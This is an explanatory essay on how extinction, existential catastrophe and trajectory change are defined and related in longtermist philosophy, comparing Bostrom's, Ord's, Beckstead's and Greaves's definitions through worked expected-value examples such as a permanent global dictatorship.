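# Extinction, trajectory change and the definition of existential catastrophe

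## How extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change are related

In the study of humanity's very long-run future, extinction means the premature end of humanity. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of its future's potential value, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how well the long-run future goes. These terms matter most to longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the distant future deserve great moral weight. Longtermists deciding how to give money or working time often choose between preventing extinction and making the future better if humanity survives. The terms do not match these two options neatly, because many existential catastrophes would leave humanity alive and authors disagree about whether an existential catastrophe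 is itself a kind of trajectory change.

### A dictatorship that never ends

Suppose one regime takes control of the whole world and never loses it. Humanity survives, but most people in every later generation live badly. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) lists this kind of takeover among the outcomes that worry analysts of existential risk even though humanity does not go extinct. The entry *Existential risk* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, opens with a definition that also lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside human extinction. Such a dictatorship therefore usually counts as an existential catastrophe, though not as extinction. Whether it also counts as a trajectory change depends on the definition used.

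Whether a permanent regime counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how bad it is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a dictator whose rule is perfectly stable. The resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. If a harsh regime left the future with, say, 2 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had, and a mild one left it with 95 per cent, both would make the future permanently worse. But only the harsh regime would be an existential catastrophe on the usual definitions, which require a drastic loss.

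Unlike past dictatorships, either regime would involve lock-in, meaning that civilisation would enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Michelle Hutchinson (2026) points out in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's natural death. Advanced AI might prevent this by making rulers immortal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes another route to lock-in. AI systems that enforce a constitution could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original, so the rules need not drift over time. Lock-in could also start with a short hold on power. A dictator who secures ten years might use them to secure twenty more, and within those twenty reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Greaves adds a case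 in which lock-in has happened but only the regime's inner circle knows that its hold is permanent, while everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt.

Usually, though, people have to judge such an event before they know how it ends, so they use expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the harsh regime is worth 2. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling early enough for humanity to recover completely, the expected value of the future just after the takeover is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2, or 11.8 units. Most of the expected value has been lost, even though the regime may collapse within a decade.

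### Parfit's comparison and the long run

Longtermists measure a disaster mainly by the future it removes. Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) with a passage from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the largest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the war that kills everyone also removes nearly all the history people might have had.

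With a population of eight billion, the lesser war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and total war would also kill the remaining 80 million. Bostrom compares those 80 million deaths with the number of people who would never live as a result. He estimates at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, assuming a billion people are alive at a time for a billion years and not counting any settlement of space.

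Parfit's comparison of two wars implicitly assumes that the survivors of the lesser war recover. Greaves describes a nuclear war whose survivors remain at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. If the lesser war ends this way, much of the difference between the two wars disappears, and the war that kills 99 per cent belongs in the same category as the harsh dictatorship. Bostrom takes this view of non-extinction catastrophes generally, calling them "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

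A picture from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, puts both kinds of loss on one scale. Draw a curve with time along the bottom and, as its height, the value that humanity achieves at each moment. The total value of the future, *V*, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height *v̄* multiplied by the duration *τ*:

*V* = *v̄* × *τ*

Extinction shortens the curve, while a permanent dictatorship lowers it. If a free civilisation's curve would have stayed at a steady height for a billion years, the area under the harsh regime's curve over that time is the same as the area under the curve of a free civilisation that dies out after 20 million years. This picture works only for theories on which value can be assigned to particular times and added up. It does not work, for instance, for a theory on which value depends on the average wellbeing of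 everyone who ever lives.

### What Beckstead meant by a trajectory change

Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had used "trajectory" more loosely. He defined the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold, including how rich and happy people are, which technologies they have, how far science and culture have developed, and how well things are going all things considered. One can think of it as a stack of graphs, each plotting one of these variables over time. A trajectory change is a slight or significant alteration to that course.

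Beckstead distinguished trajectory change from two more familiar ways of doing good. Curing a child's blindness brings proximate benefits, which are short-run and fairly predictable. Saving a child's life may also speed up development, if the country's economy then grows very slightly faster. Neither necessarily changes where the world is heading. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mostly sped up something inevitable. The US Constitution's drafters, by contrast, could easily have produced a different document, and the one they produced became hard to alter once it was in force. Social scientists call such effects path dependence. Their stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Beckstead had in mind effects that last far longer.

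The definition sets no minimum size. Beckstead gives the destruction of a dolphin species that people really loved as an example of a small trajectory change, and the prevention of an existential catastrophe as an example of an extreme one. Prevention counts because the comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, even if the world seems to the people living in it to have stayed on the same course. A resistance movement that stops the dictatorship from taking power changes the trajectory by as much as the dictatorship would have.

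### Three ways of relating the terms

As Beckstead uses the terms, existential catastrophes are an extreme type of trajectory change. Extinction, the harsh regime and the mild regime all change the trajectory. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead's doctoral dissertation from the same month, however, puts existential risk reduction and trajectory changes under separate headings in its list of ways to affect the far future. This may be only a way of organizing the list, since the dissertation's main thesis concerns the general trajectory of our descendants and so covers both.

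Bostrom read the post before publication, and Beckstead printed Bostrom's e-mailed reply underneath it. Bostrom argued that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes: "Becoming permanently locked into some radically suboptimal state is an xrisk [existential risk]." The harsh dictatorship fits this description, but the mild one presumably doesn't, because a future that keeps 95 per cent of its value is hardly "radically" suboptimal.

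The two statements are compatible as classifications. It can be true both that all existential catastrophes are trajectory changes and that many trajectory changes are existential catastrophes, just as all oaks are trees and many of the trees in a given wood are oaks. Beckstead and Bostrom disagreed about how much lasting changes too small to count as catastrophes matter, which is a question about priorities and about what futures are likely.

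Other authors define the terms so that they don't overlap. Eevee (2021), in *Thoughts on "trajectory changes"*, a short post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses a definition from the Forethought Foundation. It defines trajectory changes as very long-lasting improvements to the value achieved at every time, on condition that no existential catastrophe occurs. They turn merely acceptable futures into good ones. On this usage, preventing the harsh dictatorship is only existential risk reduction, while softening the mild one is a trajectory change. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a similar separation. An action has "existential impact" by changing the probability of catastrophe, and "trajectory impact" by changing how good the world is if no catastrophe happens. A single action can have both, and the two add up to its whole effect on expected value without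 counting any benefit twice.

The EA Forum's reference entry *Trajectory change* does not fit neatly into either camp. It defines the term as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, and counts existential risk reduction among the interventions that aim at such changes. A forum user, WilliamKiely, objected that existential risk reduction does not seem to meet this definition. That is only partly right. Extinction meets the definition because it lowers the value of every later moment to zero, but reducing the risk changes only the probability of extinction. Kiely's other objection is stronger. A policy might make the next few decades somewhat worse but leave humanity much better prepared for later dangers. Most people would call that a positive trajectory change, even though value does not rise at every point.

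Kiely remembered the usage in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as similar, but the book's layout divides the outcomes in yet another way. One part, on trajectory changes, has chapters on moral change and value lock-in. A separate part, on safeguarding civilisation, covers extinction, collapse and stagnation. A permanent dictatorship, which fixes the ruler's values for good, fits most naturally under trajectory changes, whereas an author who follows the Forethought Foundation's wording has to class the harsh version as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's later essay series, *Better Futures*, makes a division similar to the book's. It treats avoiding near-term catastrophes such as human extinction as one approach to improving the future, and explores a complementary one.

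### What it would mean for the distinction to collapse

Preventing catastrophe and changing the trajectory overlap so much that one might see no real distinction between them. That view could mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

On Beckstead's usage, "trajectory change" and "existential catastrophe" would refer to the same events only if every lasting loss, however slight, counted as an existential catastrophe, and the mild dictatorship is a lasting loss that doesn't. On the exclusive usage, no event can be both. "Extinction" and "existential catastrophe" don't refer to the same events either, since the harsh dictatorship is an existential catastrophe without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* also denies that human extinction is sufficient for existential catastrophe. This is true if "human" refers to the species because, as Greaves notes, a successor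 with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing could replace *Homo sapiens* without any disaster from an impartial point of view. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all Earth-originating intelligent life, so he wouldn't count such a replacement as extinction, and he considers every premature extinction in this wider sense an existential catastrophe.

Whether extinction and the worst surviving futures are equally bad is a separate question from how to classify them, and the answer depends on moral theory. If the harsh regime keeps 2 per cent of the future's value, it loses 98 per cent, which is proportionally close to the 100 per cent lost in immediate extinction. The absolute difference is still large, because 2 per cent of a billion-year future is worth as much as 20 million years of free civilisation. If life under the regime contains more suffering than happiness, the regime is worse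 than extinction. Greaves observes that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering may not think extinction is bad, but would still be likely to class a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

The claim could instead be practical, that the same actions serve both aims. Some do, and Hutchinson's examples are a pause in AI development, which would give more time to prepare for all sorts of risks, and good whistleblower rules at AI companies. Other work, such as direct defences against engineered pandemics that could kill everyone, helps mainly with one aim. Equal badness would not settle what to do either, because, as Beckstead argued, the size of a problem is weak evidence about where effort does most good without some idea of how tractable the problem is and how many people already work on it.

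Reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with improving the value of the future. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming it would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5 per cent. If a surviving free civilisation is worth 100 units and extinction is worth nothing, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and forming it has a value of 95.

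## Definitions based on humanity's lost potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) liked this definition because it draws a natural line and is easy to understand, but thought it missed some cases. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion or escape. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades, and everyone dies.

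Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but humanity had little left to lose by then. Once the regime was secure, humanity was going to die out eventually, if not from the eruption then perhaps from an asteroid or a plague. Stopping the takeover would have done far more to protect the long-run future than storing food for a volcanic winter. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore wanted a definition under which the takeover is the catastrophe.

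Greaves finds other faults in the simple definition that better wording can fix. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. The Earth becoming uninhabitable need not be terrible if its people live just as well on other planets. But the end of life from Earth would be no less of a catastrophe if an unrelated alien civilisation survived. The best extinction definition Greaves can find is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

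This still leaves out the regime. It also leaves out a case in which extreme climate change permanently and greatly reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't make extinction happen sooner.

### Bostrom's definitions of 2002 and 2013

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had already given a broader definition. It sorts risks by how many people they threaten (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

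"Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom's examples for a single person include severe permanent brain injury and life imprisonment, which leave the victim alive but without most of the life they hoped for. Humanity could likewise survive in a crippled state. A disaster can be horrific and still count as endurable if humanity could recover from it. Examples include a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years and a worldwide dark age that eventually passed.

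Most later writers quote the definition in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which says an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction at the eventual end of the universe. In 2002 Bostrom had excluded this case in a separate remark, on the ground that a civilisation that lasted until its resources ran out could have realised a good part of its potential. The word "desirable" specifies which potential matters. A regime able to build prisons on a thousand planets has plenty of potential in the ordinary sense, but lacks the potential for desirable development.

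Both definitions describe a risk, and whether a risk exists depends partly on what people know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because people at the time could not rule out the disaster.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the 2013 definition gives the right answer about the supervolcano. The regime's rise destroys humanity's potential, so the catastrophe happens thousands of years before the eruption. The definition does not specify how large a loss is "drastic" or exactly what "potential" means. Some writers adopt the definition but use only part of it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 journal review, cites Bostrom's definition and notes that it includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias,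 but covers only scenarios related to extinction.

### The four classes of existential catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, after T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". The division depended on whether humanity ever became "posthuman", meaning that technology had given people much greater abilities and much longer lives. His 2013 classes depend instead on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest it could feasibly achieve.

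In the 2013 scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. This category has no subclasses. The 2002 paper gives the example of an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms, then kills nearly everyone it infects and leaves no survivors able to carry on.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

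- *Unrecovered collapse.* Humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. This might happen if a war destroyed industry after people had already used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract.
- *Plateauing.* Progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. A world government with advanced surveillance might block new technology for good, and the 2002 paper gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type.
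- *Recurrent collapse.* Civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. Each new civilisation might, for instance, rediscover nuclear weapons and destroy itself with them.

Recurrent collapse is the least plausible of these. It requires a cause that brings down civilisation every time but never kills everyone, and it requires that no civilisation learn enough from the ruins of the last one to avoid the same fate. The more cycles there are, the more likely it is that one ends differently.

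Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The flaw is dismal if only a small part of the value that was otherwise achievable can now be achieved, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later. A technologically mature civilisation that reforms itself after a century under a cruel government is not irremediably flawed, and one with a permanent but slight injustice is not dismally flawed.

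Bostrom divides flawed realisation into two kinds. In *unconsummated realisation*, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. In *ephemeral realisation*, things go well at first, but the way humanity reached maturity makes decline inevitable. The 2002 paper describes one way this could happen. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Those that spent resources on play, or on anything else that did not help them compete, would lose ground to those that spent everything on competing, and the most competitive activities might not involve consciousness. Bostrom thought that perhaps only a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, could stop this.

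Subsequent ruination covers civilisations that reach maturity in a good state but later lose their prospects. Bostrom's 2002 example, which he then classed as a whimper, is a war in the distant future against hostile aliens with much better technology. He thought the present generation could safely leave this danger to its descendants. Unlike in ephemeral realisation, the decline was not already bound to happen when the civilisation reached maturity.

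### Rich futures that count as catastrophes

Bostrom's main example of unconsummated realisation is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced conscious minds. People might bring this about by handing over more and more work to AI systems, or by copying themselves into computers, without knowing that computers cannot have experiences. The resulting society could be rich and technologically advanced, and its machines might even claim to be conscious. But if wellbeing requires consciousness, nobody would benefit from the wealth.

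This future is not an extinction in Bostrom's broad sense, because the machines are intelligent and come from Earth. It counts as a catastrophe only because it is worth so little. Greaves's definition of extinction requires sentience as well as intelligence, so under that definition the same future is an extinction regardless of its value.

Bostrom also includes futures with vast numbers of conscious minds that are far less happy than they could have been. Suppose a mature civilisation supports a trillion people, each with a life worth 2 units, when the same resources could have given each of them a life worth 100. Nobody need be miserable, and if the eight billion people alive today had lives worth 50 units each, this civilisation would contain five times as much wellbeing as the present world. But it would have only 2 per cent of the wellbeing it could have had, and if nobody could ever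 change that, it would be a flawed realisation.

This is very different from the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe". No disaster happens, and the people in this civilisation might reasonably consider their history a success. Its trajectory rises and stays high, but a much higher one was possible.

### How much depends on value judgments

Bostrom notes in the 2013 paper that his definitions of human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, while those of flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgment. An observer could check whether everyone had died or technology had stopped developing without any view about what makes a life good, but would need such a view to judge whether a civilisation of a trillion people was dismally flawed.

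The answers can vary a great deal. If everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries for as long as humanity lasts, most people would be delighted. But a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, might consider this a terrible waste if mature technology could have produced thousands of times more.

In 2002, Bostrom raised the possibility that a good future must include as many as possible of the people alive now, since many of them would like to live to see a posthuman future. On this view, even a smooth transition to a posthuman future eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would die before it happened. The deaths of 150,000 people a day would be part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom did not try to settle whether this view is right.

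Bostrom changed his position on extinction. In his 2002 paper, he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, as Arthur Schopenhauer argued, then a choice by humanity to stop reproducing should not count as an existential disaster. Under his 2013 definition, premature extinction is an existential catastrophe even if some moral theory finds it benign. People who disagree about the ethics of extinction can therefore still agree on whether an extinction event is an existential catastrophe, but the term no longer always means something bad.

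Permanent stagnation also involves some value judgment. Its criteria are descriptive, but calling it a catastrophe reflects a belief that a technologically mature future would be much better than a less advanced one. In the 2002 paper, this belief leads to the conclusion that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, because failing to develop it would itself be one. A peaceful farming society that lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable would therefore be an existential catastrophe. People who think such a society would be good enough can agree that it meets Bostrom's criteria and still deny that it is a catastrophe. A commenter on a post about these definitions, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, complained of the "radical utopianism" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk. The complaint has some force against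 including the farming society, but much less against including the supervolcano regime, which almost anyone would consider terrible.

### Ord's definition and classification

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortens the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defines an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He doesn't mention extinction because, as Greaves explains, a humanity that no longer exists has no potential left. He doesn't mention permanence either, but his discussion makes clear that he means the destruction to be permanent. He also includes under "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that humans might create or become.

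The destruction need not be total. Ord would still call it an existential catastrophe if civilisation collapsed for good but some very minor kinds of flourishing remained possible, or if there were a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the exact threshold vague. Convergence Analysis suggests adding "the vast majority of" humanity's potential to the definition, since readers might otherwise assume "destruction" means complete destruction. It puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category of "non-existential trajectory changes", which would include the mild dictatorship that keeps 95 per cent of the future's value.

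Ord classifies existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into. It could be a world without humans, which is extinction, or a world without civilisation, which is unrecoverable collapse. The remaining possibility is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has "little or no value". He divides dystopias further by how many of the people living in them want them:

- *Undesired dystopias.* Nobody wants the outcome, but nobody can change it alone. Each person might do best by using as much of a scarce resource as possible, for example, until everyone is worse off.
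- *Enforced dystopias.* A small group imposes its will on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- *Desired dystopias.* Most people are content with a world that is in fact much worse than it could have been. Ord's examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice and one that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion. Another is a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

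A dystopia in this sense need not be worse than the present. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved, then merely locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. This could happen if humanity irrevocably gave up further technological progress. He admits that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe just because it falls far short of the best. But he compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate harm but may be catastrophic in the long term.

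The comparison with an uneducated child is persuasive up to a point. The child grows into an adult who is worse off than that same person could have been. But if humanity gave up technological progress, many of the people who would have enjoyed the better future would never exist, so it is less obvious that anyone would be deprived of it. Whether this matters depends on whether failing to create happy people is a loss.

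Every regime ends eventually, so Ord also has to explain what makes a dystopia unrecoverable. He counts a dystopia if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely than it was before to fall into extinction or collapse rather than fulfil its potential. The supervolcano regime clearly qualifies. A regime that left humanity's prospects intact when it fell would be a new dark age, which Ord explicitly excludes, however terrible.

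This approach dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do with the volcano. Suppose carbon emissions this century made a later collapse all but certain. Ord would say the existential catastrophe happened this century, even if civilisation continued for several hundred years. He includes such disasters when he estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, even though their worst effects come later.

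### Where the two schemes differ

Bostrom's classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens afterwards, while Ord's depend on the kind of world that remains. The table shows where some futures seem to belong in each scheme, including a few that neither Bostrom nor Ord classifies.

| Future | Bostrom's 2013 class | Ord's class |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Human extinction | Extinction |
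| Survivors of a war never rebuild civilisation | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A comfortable world gives up new technology forever | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia (desired) |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers again and again | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) | No obvious place |
| A regime with mature technology keeps most people miserable | Flawed realisation (unconsummated) | Unrecoverable dystopia (enforced) |
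| People choose to replace themselves with unfeeling machines | Flawed realisation (unconsummated) | Unrecoverable dystopia (desired) |
| Aliens destroy a thriving interstellar civilisation | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

Ord classes any permanent dictatorship as an unrecoverable dystopia, whatever its technology. Bostrom classes it as permanent stagnation if the regime stops technology from maturing and as flawed realisation if it doesn't. In 2002 he likewise listed oppressive world governments under both crunches and shrieks. Ord's scheme is easier to use for someone who wants to know how bad life would be. However, Bostrom's scheme separates the factual question of whether a regime has blocked technology from the judgement that a technologically mature society is a dismal failure, which requires a theory of value.

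Despite these differences, Greaves calls the two definitions "essentially equivalent", and on most moral views they cover nearly the same futures. They differ for someone who believes that even the best possible human future would be no better than an empty universe. On that view humanity has no valuable potential to destroy, so its early extinction would not be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, though it would be by Bostrom's 2013 definition.

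## Definitions based on lost expected value

Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe if humanity might still escape. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, though rebels have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used a similar case to argue that either answer is awkward under Bostrom's wording. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as they have to prevent extinction. But if it is one, and humanity then escapes and recovers, it did not cause the permanent loss of potential that the definition requires.

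They concluded that potential comes in degrees. The takeover reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it. Measuring the reduction requires an account of what potential is, which Ord deliberately left open in *The Precipice*.

### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves rejects defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible, because the takeover would then destroy none of it. The regime could still fall and a free civilisation flourish, so the best possible future is the same as before. Taken literally, the definition might not even count extinction as a loss, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. Considering only realistic futures would exclude such possibilities, but a realistic future is just one that is likely enough, so the definition would then depend on probabilities.

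*If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, raises a different objection to defining potential as the set of futures open to humanity. This set includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering, so the definition oddly implies that extinction is bad partly because it rules those out. Maheshwari suggests either counting only good futures as potential or saying that extinction is bad because it destroys humanity's positive potential. Neither change solves the problem of the dictatorship, under which good futures are still possible but much less likely.

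If humanity's potential means the expected value of its future, a regime that makes a free future less likely reduces that potential. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and life under the regime is worth nothing. A 1 per cent chance of escape then gives the future an expected value of 1, so nearly all of humanity's potential has been lost, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

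Ord also considered a third reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as possible. Suppose the regime would have a 60 per cent chance of falling if everyone resisted at once, but most people are too frightened to try, so the actual chance is 1 per cent. On this reading, humanity keeps 60 per cent of its potential after the takeover. Greaves objects that many scenarios people worry about are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Assuming the best possible conduct excludes those scenarios from the definition.

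This objection is convincing if the purpose is to pick out events worth preventing, but the third reading is closer to ordinary usage. A teacher can say that a gifted student has great potential while thinking the student will probably drop out. Bostrom's own usage may be different again, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord understood it as a comparison with the most optimistic future humanity could reach. Greaves's conclusion that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value is better read as advice on how to use the word than as an account of what earlier authors meant. She thinks it would be less confusing to drop the word from the official definition and refer to expected value directly.

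### One takeover, two catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they mean whatever one cares about, so the definition doesn't presuppose utilitarianism or any other moral theory.

Suppose that the dictatorship takes over and that the last chance of escape later disappears, perhaps because the regime perfects its surveillance. Ignoring all other dangers, the expected value of the future changes as follows:

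| Stage | Expected value | Units lost | Share of the remaining value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | | |
| After the takeover, with a 1 per cent chance of escape | 1 | 99 | 99 per cent |
| After the last chance disappears | 0 | 1 | 100 per cent |

Each event destroys a large fraction of the expected value that existed just before it, so there are two existential catastrophes. If the regime fell instead, expected value would jump back from 1 to 100, which the paper calls an existential eucatastrophe.

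It is debatable whether the second loss should count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who could prevent only one of the two events should clearly prevent the takeover, which loses 99 times as much value. The definition obscures this difference because it measures each loss against what was left at the time. Still, a unit is not a small amount if the free future would have lasted a billion years. It is also all that people living under the regime have left to work for. Calling its loss an existential catastrophe seems reasonable, as long as nobody infers that all existential catastrophes are equally bad.

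Measuring losses this way causes more trouble when a decline is gradual. If 44 setbacks in a row each removed a tenth of the remaining expected value, less than 1 per cent of the original would be left, but no single setback would be large enough to count. The definition works here only if one treats the whole decline as a single event.

### Actual losses and expected losses

A definition could avoid probabilities by using the amount of value an event actually destroys. Greaves considers this a reasonable alternative. In the dictatorship example, the takeover would then have a 99 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, and nobody could be certain whether it was one until the regime fell or humanity died out. People could still talk about existential risk in the usual way, since preventing the takeover would prevent something very likely to be an existential catastrophe.

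The drawback is that trivial acts might count as existential catastrophes. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes the stranger's day, and therefore which children they later have. A century afterwards, one of the stranger's descendants sets up a permanent dictatorship that would otherwise never have existed. Helping the stranger actually destroyed most of the future's value. Greaves finds it a little strange to call this an existential catastrophe, but not obviously harmful. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers, because refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster in some equally unpredictable way.

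One way to exclude the road crossing is to require that the damage be part of the catastrophe itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of that disaster. But then neither human extinction nor a permanent dictatorship would qualify, because nearly all the value they destroy lies in the long future that follows. Another way is to count only losses that follow predictably from the event, which is already close to a definition based on expected loss.

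Actual loss is the more convenient notion for some calculations. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates the probability of avoiding a "near-total loss of value" this century from the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the whole future only if the catastrophic outcomes are worth roughly nothing. If "catastrophe" includes any takeover that destroys most expected value, it also includes takeovers followed by a complete recovery. With a 10 per cent chance of recovery, the future after a takeover would have an expected value of 10 units, which the multiplication would leave out.

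### Greaves's formula

To make the expected-value definition precise, Greaves first has to say what the lost fraction is a fraction of. It can't be all the value in the universe. If distant aliens whom humanity never meets are going to enjoy 10,000 units of wellbeing, human extinction removes 100 units out of 10,100, or about 1 per cent. She therefore takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

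*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>*C*</sub>] > *α* × (*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>*X*</sub>])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *V* is the value of each complete course that history could take.
- *p* gives the probability of each course of history on the evidence that a particular person has at a particular time.
- *E*[*V*, *p*] is the expected value of the world under those probabilities.
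- *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity.
- *p*<sub>*C*</sub> and *p*<sub>*X*</sub> are the probabilities after an adjustment that makes *C* or *X* certain.
- *α* is the large fraction, a number less than 1. She suggests that 90 per cent would be reasonable, and so would 50 per cent.

The left side is the expected value lost through *C*, and the right side is a large fraction of the expected value lost through extinction. With the aliens included, the world is worth 10,100 units before the takeover, 10,001 after it and 10,000 if humanity dies out. The takeover loses 99 units and extinction would lose 100, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if *α* is 90 per cent. The aliens' value appears in every term and cancels out. For the same reason, the formula does not require a natural zero on the scale of value.

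The benchmark is immediate, painless extinction because a delayed extinction would leave some of humanity's future intact, and the suffering of a violent end would make the loss larger. Some events could cause a greater loss than the benchmark. If the future had an expected value of 100 units, a regime that made life so bad that this value fell to −50 would cause a loss of 150 units, one and a half times as much as extinction.

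The formula fails for anyone who thinks that painless extinction would be an improvement. The right side is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing, for which the left side is zero, would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and accepts that people who disagree would need another benchmark.

The benchmark must also specify what happens after extinction. In a 2024 commentary on the paper, Vasco Grilo argued that human extinction would be very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe unless advanced AI caused it, because another intelligent and sentient species would probably evolve. Grilo put the chance of permanent loss after a repeat of the mass extinction of 66 million years ago at about 0.05 per cent. This is the probability that no such species appears within a billion years if the average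 wait is 132 million years. The evidence for this figure is weak, because people know of only one case in which intelligence like their own evolved, and they could only have found themselves on a planet where it did.

Even if Grilo is right about evolution, human extinction can be a small loss under the formula only if *X* means that intelligent, sentient life from Earth ends and never returns. If *X* means that present-day humanity disappears, human extinction always counts as a total loss, because *C* and *X* are the same event.

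### When bad news looks like a catastrophe

When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition online, one reader objected that it seemed to count discoveries as catastrophes. Suppose astronomers calculate that a comet will almost certainly hit the Earth. The expected value of the future falls sharply as soon as they do the calculation, but the calculation hasn't harmed anyone. Another reader remarked that people could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

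Greaves examines the problem through a case she calls Secret Lock-in. Only the inner circle of a dictatorship knows that the regime's hold on power is permanent, while everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. She asks what happens if the public finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only informs people of it.

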